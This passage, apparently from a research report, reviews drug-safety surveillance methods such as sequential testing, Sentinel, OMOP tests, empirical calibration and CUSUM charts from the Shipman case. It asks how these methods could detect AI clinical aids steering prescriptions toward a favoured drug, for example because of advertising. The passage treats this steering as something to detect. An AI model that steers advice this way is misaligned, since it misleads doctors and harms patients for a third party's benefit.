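Several teams have since tested whether routine health records would have revealed rofecoxib's heart risk sooner. Wahab and colleagues used claims data for about 250,000 Australian veterans. They divided the number of patients who went to hospital with a heart attack after starting rofecoxib by the number who had done so before starting it. If the drug had no effect, the ratio should be close to 1 after adjusting for general trends. Within a year of the government's decision to subsidise the drug, the ratio was 1.89, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.35 to 2.66. This signal came about a year before the one from Australian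 spontaneous reports.

But claims data can also be slower. Wahab and colleagues also examined the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which can cause heart failure. Two measures of disproportionality produced a signal in 2000 from a single report, whereas the claims data produced none until 2005. Australia did not subsidise rosiglitazone until late 2003, so the claims database contained few users at first.

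In European health records covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found a signal for rofecoxib as early as the third quarter of 2000. The estimated risk was 4.5 times that of people not taking the drug at first, and later settled at about twice. Their method did not correct for confounding, so the early figure may partly reflect which patients received rofecoxib first.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated the exercise with British primary care records. They found a signal after two years when they compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use. They found one after three years when they compared patients who had such an event with similar patients who had not. The estimated risk in this second comparison barely changed, from 1.48 times the baseline after two years to 1.46 after three, but the third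 year added enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.

All these researchers knew which drug and which side effect to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to find this pair among thousands, and a search that broad produces false alarms.

### Checking the data repeatedly

A regulator who wants an early warning has to test the data repeatedly as they arrive, and each test can raise a false alarm. If an analyst applies an ordinary 5% test ten times to a growing set of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Sequential testing uses a stricter threshold, which keeps that chance at 5% over the whole surveillance period.

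Drug and vaccine researchers often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. It compares two explanations for the number of adverse events so far. Under the first, the drug is harmless and the average number of events is μ, which the analyst works out from past rates or from similar patients. Under the second, the drug multiplies the risk by some factor greater than 1. Older sequential tests required the analyst to choose this factor in advance. The maxSPRT uses the factor that fits the data best, which is the observed number of events, c, divided by μ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio (LLR) then measures how much better the second explanation fits:

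LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

If c is no greater than μ, the LLR is zero. The analyst raises an alarm the first time the LLR reaches a limit, which depends on how long surveillance will last. If surveillance will end when a harmless drug would have produced 20 events, the limit is about 3.6.

Suppose that 10 events would be expected by now. With 19 events the LLR is 3.2, and with 20 it is 3.9, so the twentieth event triggers the alarm. A single test at the 5% level would need only 16 events. The sequential test needs four more because it allows the data to be checked at any time. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) examines a version that allows no alarm until a minimum number of events has occurred, so that one or two early coincidences can't trigger it.

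Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, applied the maxSPRT to past data from nine US health plans, simulating real-time monitoring. They tested five known harmful effects, with rofecoxib among the drugs, and two negative controls, which are pairs of a drug and an event with no causal link. The test detected four of the five known effects, 13 to 39 months after the start of surveillance, and raised no alarm for the negative controls. If monitoring had begun when the FDA approved rofecoxib, a signal 13 to 39 months later would have come between June 2000 and August 2002, at least two years before the drug was withdrawn.

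One success comes from vaccine monitoring. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines the vaccination and medical records of several US health plans, and *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues) describes a system for testing such data as they accumulate. After the FDA licensed a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) in 2005, weekly monitoring detected an excess of febrile seizures (convulsions caused by fever). *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein and colleagues, 2010) found that the risk 7 to 10 days after vaccination was about twice as high as when children received the measles-mumps-rubella and varicella vaccines as separate injections on the same day, or roughly one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. In February 2008, the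 government's vaccine advisers dropped their preference for the combined vaccine.

The conditions for detection were unusually good. The records contained the exact vaccine and date, the seizures came within a few days of each other, and parents usually take a child who has had a seizure to a doctor. Children who had the separate injections were a natural comparison group. Even so, nearly two and a half years passed between the licence and the change in advice.

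### The Sentinel system

In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build a system for actively monitoring drugs on the market. That system, Sentinel, leaves patients' records with the insurers and health systems that hold them. These organizations convert the records to a common format, run analysis programs that Sentinel sends them, and return only summary results. As of October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative listed 138.7 million people whose records were still growing and 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings. A newer part of the system links claims to electronic health records for more than 25 million patients, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Improving the Surveillance of Medical Product Safety* (2024). The health records add clinical details that claims lack.

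The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to investigate suspicions it already has. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists 86 studies over three years. These studies contributed to one product withdrawal and four label changes, and for 17 of them the FDA concluded that it did not need to act.

Sentinel can also search without a particular side effect in mind, using TreeScan, software that tests a drug against a wide range of diagnoses at once. The FDA tried this in 2022 on three products, each with at least 25,000 new users, and then made it routine. For semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, most alerts were known side effects such as nausea, or conditions that its users tend to have anyway. Across all the drugs scanned so far, two alerts led to a formal investigation, and the FDA closed both at the preliminary stage. These searches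 have not yet uncovered a new danger, perhaps because the drugs had none that could be detected in insurance claims.

### The parts of detection lag

Detection lag is the time between when an effect starts and when someone recognises it. For a regulator, the time taken to act also matters, so the table divides the whole delay into four parts.

| Part | What has to happen | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|---:|
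| Accrual | Enough events occur to stand out from chance | Known drug effects in Brown and colleagues | 13–39 months |
| Data release | Record holders make usable data available | Estimate by Patadia and colleagues | 6–12 months |
| Analysis | Researchers design, run and check a study | Graham's Kaiser study | nearly 36 months |
| Action | The regulator changes its advice or the product leaves the market | VIGOR results to new label | 22 months |

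The slowest figures add up to about nine years. Rofecoxib was withdrawn sooner than that, five years and four months after approval, partly because different kinds of research went on at the same time. The fastest figures for accrual and data release, plus an optimistic three months each for analysis and action, still add up to 25 months.

Sentinel has shortened some parts of the delay in detecting drug harms more than others. Its size lets it accumulate data on a new drug's users faster, but a study still has to wait for enough patients to start taking the drug. Of 12 drugs for which the FDA planned Sentinel studies at approval, seven were still at the stage of counting users to see whether a study was feasible. Some data are also slow to be released. In October 2025, Sentinel's data for 2024 and possibly 2023 were probably incomplete, and its Medicaid data ended in 2021.

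Ready-made programs speed up the analysis, but one result often raises questions that require another. In 2019, the FDA identified a possible link between heart defects in babies and two drugs for sleepiness, modafinil and armodafinil. Sentinel analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no such link, and a 2022 analysis found no link to other birth defects. The FDA was still reviewing the 2022 result when the Sentinel Operations Center published its assessment in September 2025. Staffing may also delay action. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from the loss of staff a year earlier.

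A drug stays the same while researchers study it, but an AI model can be replaced within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At a similar pace, a surveillance system with a 25-month lag would produce findings about a model long after most users had stopped using it.

Frequent replacement also weakens the signal. Suppose an analyst pools two years of prescriptions during which doctors used four versions of a model for equal periods, and only one version favoured drug A. The average effect is then a quarter of what it would be if all four versions had favoured the drug equally, and the analyst needs 16 times as many prescriptions to detect it. But a tilt can outlast one version if its cause lies outside the model, such as an advertising contract or instructions that a company gives to each new model. In that case, the analyst should monitor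 the product that doctors use and treat a change of version as one event in its history.

### Applying these methods to AI advice

Spontaneous reporting depends on someone noticing an injury and suspecting its cause. A patient who receives drug A instead of an equally suitable drug B has no injury, so neither the patient nor the doctor has anything to report. If drug A later causes a side effect, the report will name the drug but probably not the AI system that recommended it. Doctors missed the connection between rofecoxib and heart attacks even though the drug was in patients' medical records, and those records often don't show that a chatbot was used.

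Sequential testing requires knowing who was exposed. Brown and colleagues could tell from pharmacy claims who had taken rofecoxib, so they could calculate how many heart attacks to expect in that group. Without a record of which doctors use an AI aid, an analyst cannot calculate the expected number of prescriptions among its users.

With such a record, steering would be easier to detect than a side effect in one respect: the outcome is the prescription itself, so the analyst does not have to wait for patients to fall ill. The FDA has already used Sentinel to follow prescribing. During a shortage of injectable methotrexate in 2023, it used a part of Sentinel's data that partners update more often to look for changes in the drug's use among cancer patients. It found a decline in adults but little change in children.

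Detecting such a small effect would use up much of the time saved. The maxSPRT can detect a doubling of risk when only about 10 events are expected. The cautious estimate from the advertising test, a rise in drug A's share from 35% to 35.25%, is a relative increase of only 0.7%. The LLR would not typically reach even a limit of 4 until the expected number of drug A prescriptions was about 157,000, out of some 449,000 prescriptions in all. This assumes that the analyst knows the expected share exactly. If confounding makes the estimate of that share slightly too low, the test will eventually raise an alarm about a neutral aid.

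An investigator without exposure records could compare the timing of an aid's adoption with total prescriptions. *The Tell-Tale Heart* describes a study of this kind at two Boston hospitals. Hospital stays for heart attacks were 18.5% higher while both rofecoxib and celecoxib were on the market, and the excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. The researchers did not need to know which patients had taken the drugs. A sudden end to an effect is stronger evidence than its gradual start, so the day a hospital switches off an AI aid could be informative. But many other influences could hide a much smaller change, such as 0.7%.

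### Algorithmovigilance

Some researchers want a version of drug-safety monitoring designed for AI. In 2021, Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that hospitals keep evaluating AI systems after approval, using data from other places and periods, and study how staff use them in practice. Patients, clinicians and developers could report an "adverse AI-system reaction", giving the software version, how the data were processed and the events that led to the error. Common terms would let analysts combine reports from different hospitals, and a public database would list each system's known problems.

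Reports on AI medical devices suggest that the details are hard to get. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports that the FDA had received about devices with AI functions. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%) and found too little information to tell in another 148 (35%). These devices had at least gone through the FDA, which has an established channel for complaints about them, whereas a doctor who doubts a general chatbot's advice may not know where to send a report.

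Balendran and colleagues designed their reports around errors and harm, so better forms would not solve the problem of steering. Their suggestions for establishing causes are more useful. When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they can stop the drug and sometimes give it again to see whether the reaction returns, which takes time and may endanger the patient. With an AI system, investigators can safely repeat the same case and change one component at a time, as Omar and colleagues did with advertisements. After a suspicious change in prescriptions, they can run such a test only if the developer has kept the old version available.

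## Tests of surveillance methods on drugs with known effects

The researchers who re-examined rofecoxib already knew what they should find. To learn how often surveillance methods are right, researchers have to test them on many drugs, including harmless ones. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a US research programme that drug companies financed through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, ran such tests. Its researchers applied standard methods to drugs whose effects they thought they knew and counted the wrong answers.

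### The OMOP experiment

For the main experiment, reported in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (2013), Madigan, Stang and colleagues assembled 399 pairs, each matching a drug with one of four illnesses: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. In the 165 positive controls, the drug's official label warned of the illness, a reference book listed the drug as a cause, and no adequate study contradicted this. The other 234 pairs were negative controls, for which the team found no such warning, listing or evidence.

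The researchers ran seven methods, in about 1,300 versions, on five US databases with between 1.2 million and 46.5 million patients each. Four held insurance claims and one held electronic health records. They scored each version by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive control a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen negative control. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

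The best version for each illness and database scored between 0.76 and 1.00, although choosing the best settings after seeing the results probably inflates these scores. In all 20 combinations of illness and database, the highest-scoring method was a self-controlled design, which compares the same patients at different times, such as on and off a drug. Case-control studies, which compare patients who had the illness with similar patients who did not, often scored close to 0.5. So did disproportionality analysis, the technique behind the proportional reporting ratio, when the team applied it to health records. A method that did well with some settings could do no better than guessing with others.

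The methods were worse at measuring the size of an effect. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers could check this with negative controls, for which the true relative risk is 1. Intervals from the self-controlled case series, the best method on this measure, contained the true value 76% of the time on average. The figure was 63% for case-control studies and below 50% for each of the other five methods. With millions of patients, an interval becomes very narrow, but its width accounts only for chance, not for systematic error.

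A surveillance method can rank drugs well without estimating their risks accurately. *Empirical performance of a self-controlled cohort method* reports AUCs above 0.76 in every setting for the method's best versions, but the estimated risks were highly biased. A good ranking may be enough for a regulator deciding which drugs to examine first, but an investigator looking for a slight shift in prescribing needs an accurate estimate.

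These tests also involved much larger effects than steering is likely to produce. The cautious estimate for a steered AI aid is a 0.7% relative increase in drug A's share. OMOP left out pairs for which a database had too few patients to detect a 25% increase in risk. Ryan and Schuemie (2013), in *Evaluating performance of risk identification methods through a large-scale simulation*, added artificial side effects to simulated claims. When the drug at least doubled the risk, every design had an AUC above 0.90, but for smaller effects no method perfectly separated true effects from false ones.

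### The same question in different databases

Investigators usually have access to only one or two databases and can't check whether others would give the same result. In *Evaluating the impact of database heterogeneity on observational study results*, Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013) studied 53 drug-outcome pairs in ten databases, holding each study design constant across databases. With a cohort design, which compares people who take a drug with people who don't, 11 of the 53 pairs (21%) ranged from a statistically significant decrease in risk in one database to a significant increase in another. With the self-controlled case series, 19 pairs (36%) did. Results agreed in direction and significance across the databases for only nine pairs with the cohort design and five with the self-controlled case series.

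If this happened with an AI aid, one insurer could find that the aid significantly raised drug A's share while another, using the same method, found that the aid significantly lowered it. *Does design matter?* (Madigan, Ryan and Schuemie, 2013) found that changing the analysis within one database can have a similar effect. An investigator who tries several reasonable analyses and publishes only one could therefore find support for almost any conclusion.

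The disagreement persists in more recent work. In *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the design on 162 pairs of an antibiotic and a possible side effect, using two databases from the United States and one each from Britain and France. They chose pairs that suited the design, yet the AUCs were only 0.66 to 0.71. All four databases gave the same result for 33.5% of the pairs. Small patient numbers explain part of the disagreement, but agreement rose only to 46.0% among the 51 pairs with enough patients in every database.

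Combining the databases involved a trade-off between missed effects and false alarms. When a signal in any one database was enough, the method detected 88% of the known side effects but correctly cleared only 41% of the negative controls. When a signal was required in all four, it cleared 90% of the negative controls but detected only 13% of the side effects.

### Negative controls and empirical calibration

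Any effect that a method finds for a negative control must be an error. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* cites a study of influenza vaccination that used hospital stays for injury as a negative control. The vaccine could not plausibly prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, they probably differ from unvaccinated people in some other way, such as general health.

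Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used negative controls to correct study results, a procedure they called empirical calibration. They first repeated three published analyses on similar data. A cohort study found that isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, raised the odds of liver injury fourfold. A case-control study and a self-controlled case series both found that sertraline, an antidepressant, roughly doubled the risk of upper digestive bleeding. By the usual test, all three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

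The team then applied the same three analyses to drugs not believed to cause these illnesses. About 5% should have produced a significant result by chance.

| Analysis | Significant negative controls before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cohort, liver injury | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Case-control, bleeding | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Self-controlled case series, bleeding | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

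Calibration treats the estimates for the negative controls as draws from a normal distribution with mean m and variance t² + s². The mean, m, is the method's average bias. Sampling error, s, comes from chance and shrinks as records are added. The remaining term, t, measures how much the systematic error varies from one drug to the next, and more records do not reduce it. The analyst compares a new estimate, y, with this distribution:

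z = (y − m) / √(t² + s²)

The result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An ordinary significance test uses the same formula but assumes that m and t are both zero.

For isoniazid, y is the natural logarithm of 4.0, or 1.39, and s is about 0.20. An ordinary test gives a z of about 7. The negative controls gave m = −0.05 and t = 0.54, so the calibrated z is 1.44 / √(0.54² + 0.20²) ≈ 2.5. The finding remains statistically significant, with a calibrated p-value of 0.01.

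In the case-control analysis, m was 0.90, which means that drugs with no effect on bleeding typically appeared to multiply the odds of it by about 2.5. Sertraline's estimate of 2.2 was no higher than that, and accounting for this bias raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. In the self-controlled analysis, the p-value rose to 0.84. Sertraline may still cause bleeding, but these analyses could not distinguish it from drugs that don't.

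To see how many published findings might be affected, Schuemie and colleagues extracted results from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies. By the usual test, 82% of the estimates were significant. If the average bias (m) were zero and t were 0.25, only 38% would be, so about 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant. With m and t both at 0.5, which the team considered large but realistic, 14% would remain significant. The team assumed these values rather than measuring each study's bias, so the percentages show how sensitive the literature is to systematic error but not which findings are false.

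### The limit set by systematic error

Adding records makes an estimate more precise, even if the estimate is biased. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated patients in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. They gave each patient a trait that made both a harmless exposure and an illness slightly more likely. With their settings, about 3.3% of exposed patients and 2.9% of unexposed patients become ill, so the exposure appears to raise the risk by roughly 17%. In a small sample, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true result of no effect, but in a large sample it narrows around 17%.

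The same thing can happen to a comparison of drug shares. Suppose m is zero and t is 1 percentage point, so drug A's share typically differs by about a point between users and non-users of an AI aid for reasons unrelated to the aid. The table shows the smallest shift that an investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the formula from the advertising example and a share of 35%.

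| Prescriptions per group | Sampling error, s (points) | Detectable shift if t = 0 | Detectable shift if t = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 560,000 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 56 million | 0.009 | 0.025 | 2.8 |

Going from 560,000 to 56 million prescriptions makes the test ten times as sensitive when there is no systematic error, but makes almost no difference when t is 1. With t at 1, a shift of 0.25 points is a quarter of the typical systematic error. Even with unlimited records, a calibrated test would flag that shift about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an aid that had no effect. It would flag the two-point shift in the first hospital example about half the time.

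A t of 1 point may be optimistic. At a share of 35%, one point corresponds to about 0.04 on the logarithmic scale that Schuemie and colleagues used, and t in their three analyses ranged from 0.28 to 0.54 on that scale. An investigator would need t below 0.09 points to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 points, no matter how many prescriptions were available.

### Designs with less systematic error

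Comparing each prescriber with their own past is a promising way to lower both t and the clustering penalty, because stable differences between doctors largely cancel out.

Data on vaccines show how much this can help. In the 2022 study, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues used US health records from the 2009–10 H1N1 influenza vaccination campaign and 93 negative control outcomes, such as a bruised toe. One design compared vaccinated people with people who had visited a clinic a year earlier, adjusting for age and sex. The other, a self-controlled case series, compared the 28 days after each person's vaccination with other times in that person's records. The team checked the data monthly for nine months, with and without the maxSPRT, the test that allows for repeated checks. The table shows the share of negative controls that raised a false alarm.

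| Correction | Comparison with the previous year | Self-controlled |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, calibration removed more false alarms than the maxSPRT did, and only the two together brought the rate close to the intended 5%. The self-controlled design needed neither. Schuemie and colleagues point out that without the negative controls they would not have known this, or guessed that the comparison with the previous year was so biased.

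In their simulations, calibration also made the test miss more real effects whenever systematic error was present. They could not measure this increase in the vaccine data, which contained no positive controls.

A self-controlled design can still produce many false positives. The sertraline analysis flagged 33 of 46 negative controls. Patients often start a drug because their health has changed, which makes their own past a poor comparison. Doctors might likewise start using an AI aid when they move to a hospital that prefers different drugs. In the OMOP experiment, the best version of the same design had almost no average bias for the same illness in the same database, so the amount of bias depends on the design's settings. OMOP's version also used a statistical technique that can pull uncertain estimates towards "no effect", which may have made its results on negative controls look better.

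Including doctors who did not adopt the aid makes this a difference-in-differences comparison. Drug-safety researchers have similarly tried adding a comparison with another drug for the same condition. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* found that this partly reduced confounding but made the method miss more of the known side effects.

Averaging over separate launches of the aid can reduce systematic error, which additional records cannot do. If many hospitals adopt the aid on different dates and their systematic errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out in the average. With a t of 1 point at each hospital, averaging over about 125 hospitals would reduce t to 0.09 points. An error that all the hospitals share, such as one caused by a national price cut that coincides with most of the launches, would remain.

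To measure t, the investigator could apply the same before-and-after comparison to perhaps 50 or 100 drug choices that the aid has no reason to influence. For Practice Fusion's paid alert, these could be choices between drugs unrelated to pain. These negative controls must be open to the same kinds of bias as the choice under study. Schuemie and colleagues note that the last digit of a person's zip code would make a poor negative control in nutrition research because it would show no bias.

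Suitable choices may be hard to find when a general chatbot advises on every drug. If the aid also tilts some of the supposed negative controls, t will look too large and calibration will hide real steering. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem with a calibration method for cases in which only some of the negative controls are valid.

### Drift in insurance claims

A doctor's past decisions are a good basis for comparison only if little else has changed since. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) measured how often relationships in claims data change from year to year. They examined 242 outcomes (new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures) in the records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

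For each outcome and year between 2015 and 2020, the researchers trained one statistical model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's. They then used both models to predict the outcome for current patients. If the newer model was clearly better, the relationship between patients' records and the outcome had shifted. They found a shift among all patients taken together in 98 of 1,010 tests (9.7%), and in at least one subgroup of patients in 93.0% of the tests.

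Many of the causes had nothing to do with doctors' judgement. Of the 98 shifts, 62 occurred in 2020, when COVID-19 disrupted ordinary care. Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 involved laboratory results. For example, between 2017 and 2018 laboratories changed the formula for estimating kidney function and began recording the result under a different code. A model trained in 2017 then appeared to predict poor kidney function wrongly, although the patients were no different. Combining the old and new codes into one outcome solved that problem.

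A change in recording can also look like a change in prescribing. In 2020, claims for diabetes and high blood pressure fell because patients made fewer routine visits, while prescriptions of some of the main drugs for these conditions rose. An analyst who divided the number of prescriptions by the number of patients with a recorded diagnosis would have greatly overestimated how freely doctors were prescribing. If a hospital had introduced an AI aid that spring, the analyst could have wrongly attributed the apparent increase to the aid.

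Comparing the hospital with others over the same period would remove this error only if the drift affected all of them equally. The high figure for subgroups suggests that drift is often uneven. Doctors who adopt an AI aid early may treat different patients from those who adopt it late, and drift in one group of patients could then look like an effect of the aid.

The 93.0% figure overstates the danger in one respect, because the software searched for the patients most affected, although it confirmed the shifts on data it had set aside. Ji and colleagues also measured the accuracy of predictions, not the choice between drugs, so their results cannot be converted into a value of t in percentage points.

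### Objections to the experiments

All of these tests depend on lists of drugs with known effects, and those lists can be wrong. A label may warn of an illness that the drug does not cause, and a drug may be listed as harmless because nobody has studied it properly. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, 2022) reviewed 101 studies and found no generally accepted reference list, which makes the studies' results hard to compare. In the 2026 antibiotic study, one positive control was tendon rupture after ciprofloxacin. Only the French database showed it, but the earlier evidence was mixed, so the negative results from the other three databases may have been correct.

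Known side effects are also hard to use as test cases because doctors act on them. If doctors avoid giving a drug to vulnerable patients, or monitor them closely, the records will show less harm than the drug would otherwise cause, and a method may be marked wrong for failing to detect that harm. Negative controls are less affected by this problem. Schuemie and colleagues argue that a few mistaken controls would change the results little. They find it hard to believe that most were mistaken, which would have to be true to explain why 33 of 46 produced a significant result.

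Calibration also requires the bias to follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance the analyst can estimate correctly, as *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) points out. Schuemie and colleagues found that more complicated distributions did not improve their results for side effects. A normal distribution may fit drug choice less well, since most drugs' shares could be stable for years while a shortage or a new price moves a few of them by ten percentage points. The fitted distribution could then be too wide for most drugs and too narrow for those few.

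The bias for the drug under study must also resemble the bias for the negative controls. In the vaccine study, Schuemie and colleagues concede that assuming this is "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming that a study has no systematic error.

The experiments also concerned illness rather than the choice of a drug, so their value of t could be too high or too low for drug choices. Doctors may code an illness wrongly, and the condition that led to the prescription may itself cause the illness. Both are large sources of error in drug safety studies, but they would matter less when the outcome is the prescription itself. But insurers' lists of preferred drugs, manufacturers' promotion and competitors' prices directly influence the choice of drug, while most of them have little or no effect on heart attacks. An investigator would therefore have to measure t on drug choices themselves.

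## Harold Shipman and the search for unusual doctors

Drug-safety researchers look for an effect that many patients share. Health authorities also search records for individual doctors who practise unlike their colleagues. In Britain, the best-known reason for these searches is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients with injections of diamorphine, an opioid painkiller. Officials registered the deaths and pharmacists recorded the drugs while the murders continued. A public inquiry concluded that he killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998 and identified 218 of them, according to The National Archives.

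The drug records did expose him once. The Shipman Inquiry's *Fourth Report* (2004) describes how government inspectors checking a wholesaler's records in early 1975 noticed unusually large deliveries of pethidine, an addictive painkiller, to a pharmacy in Todmorden, Yorkshire. The pharmacy's register led them to Shipman, who had taken most of the drug himself. A court fined him in 1976, and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, warned him but let him go on practising. The next year he applied to join a practice in Hyde, near Manchester.

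Between February and August 1993, Shipman prescribed a single 30 mg ampoule of diamorphine 14 times, in the names of 13 patients. The dose was odd because it is too much for the pain of a heart attack and too little for chronic cancer pain. One page of the pharmacy's register had 12 such entries in a row. The pharmacist trusted Shipman, and a police officer who had been in the job for three months inspected the register that July and noticed nothing.

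From November 1993, Shipman prescribed diamorphine in the names of patients with cancer and kept some or all of it. The quantities he prescribed looked normal, so even an expert inspector would have had little reason to question them. Between 1992 and 1998, he illicitly obtained more than 24,000 mg of the drug and killed 143 people.

In March 1998, Linda Reynolds, a neighbouring doctor, told the coroner that Shipman had signed cremation forms for 16 patients in three months. Her own practice had about three times as many patients but only 14 deaths of any kind. According to the inquiry's *Second Report* (2003), the detective who investigated did not understand why this comparison mattered. He asked for the certificates of all the deaths that Shipman had certified in six months. There were 31, but he probably received only about 20.

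A health authority doctor then reviewed 14 of the patients' medical records. Nobody had told him about the death rates, and he found an innocent explanation for anything that struck him as odd. The police closed the case on April 17, and Shipman then killed three more patients. The police caught him because he had badly forged the will of the last one, Kathleen Grundy.

### Control charts and funnel plots

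Death certificates gave a good estimate of the number of Shipman's victims, although Richard Baker, who made the estimate, knew which doctor to examine. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how he compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local doctors. Among patients over 64 who died at home or in the practice, Baker found an excess of 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed.

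Someone who does not know needs a rule for deciding which doctors are unusual. A control chart, a tool that factories use to monitor production, supplies one. The analyst takes the expected result, e, and the amount by which results vary around it by chance, s. A doctor's observed result, y, then gets a score:

z = (y − e) / s

A common rule is to investigate when z is above 3 or below −3. An ordinary doctor's z will be above 3 by chance about one time in 740.

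Suppose doctors give drug A to a third of suitable patients on average. For a doctor with 150 such patients, s is 3.8 percentage points, so the limits are about 22% and 45%. For a doctor with 1,500, they are about 30% and 37%. A funnel plot shows all the doctors on one chart, with the number of patients on the horizontal axis and the share given drug A on the vertical axis. The limits form a funnel that narrows to the right, because doctors with few patients are more likely to have extreme results by luck.

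Real results usually vary more than chance predicts, because doctors have different habits and different patients. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, recommend adding a term, τ, for the ordinary differences between doctors or hospitals:

z = (y − e) / √(s² + τ²)

Like the systematic error in empirical calibration, τ does not shrink as records accumulate, and it can greatly change which doctors stand out. A doctor who gives drug A to 60% of 150 patients has a score of 6.9 if τ is zero. If τ is 10 points, the score is 2.5, which is within the limits. Doctors with extreme scores could also inflate the estimate of τ, making themselves harder to detect. To prevent this, analysts can pull the highest and lowest tenth of the scores in towards the rest before estimating τ.

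### Risk adjustment and cumulative sums

A doctor with many frail patients will have many deaths. Risk adjustment accounts for this by adding up each patient's probability of dying to get an expected number of deaths. Suppose that patients over 85 have a 15% chance of dying within a year and younger patients have a 0.5% chance. A doctor with 100 patients over 85 and 900 younger ones should expect 19.5 deaths, while a doctor with 10 patients over 85 and 990 younger ones should expect about 6.5. Twenty deaths would be ordinary for the first doctor but alarming for the second. However, the adjustment can use only what is in the records, and these may not show which patients are terminally ill.

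One year's deaths might not have been enough to expose Shipman. In the early 1990s, he had around 10 more deaths a year than expected, which corresponds to a z of only 1.7, according to Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman*. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which is closely related to the sequential tests used for drugs, adds up the evidence from successive years:

new total = max(0, old total + δ(z − δ/2))

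Here δ is the excess the analyst wants to detect, in standard deviations. If δ is 2, a year with a z of 1.7 adds 2 × (1.7 − 1) = 1.4 to the total. Three such years bring it to 4.2, above a typical alarm threshold of 3. By 1998, Shipman's z had reached 6.6, enough to trigger the alarm in a single year. The total never falls below zero, so credit from good years cannot hide a later problem.

### When the alarm would have sounded

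Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a similar test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. Between 1985 and his arrest 13 years later, he killed at least 150 more people. But the alarm was only theoretical because, as Spiegelhalter and Best point out, nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors.

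The test would also have flagged innocent doctors. For the inquiry, Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London applied CUSUM charts to deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities. Death rates differed more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages. *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed a threshold designed to detect an excess of two standard deviations. A version designed to detect larger excesses flagged 12.

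An investigation of the other 11 doctors found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates. If doctors were flagged at the same rates nationally, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged roughly 300 to 850 besides Shipman. An investigator would have had to check each of them without ruining their reputations.

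English regulators have used CUSUM charts to monitor hospitals since 2007. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a system that could scan around 200,000 series of deaths, one for each combination of hospital and patient type, and produced about 30 alerts a quarter. The regulator pursued 42 of the first year's 85 alerts with the hospitals concerned.

A separate system at Imperial College was critical in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. The investigation found severe failings in emergency care. The hospital had repeatedly blamed the alerts on coding problems, and an outside observer could not have ruled that out from the death rates alone.

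### Medicare's letters to high prescribers

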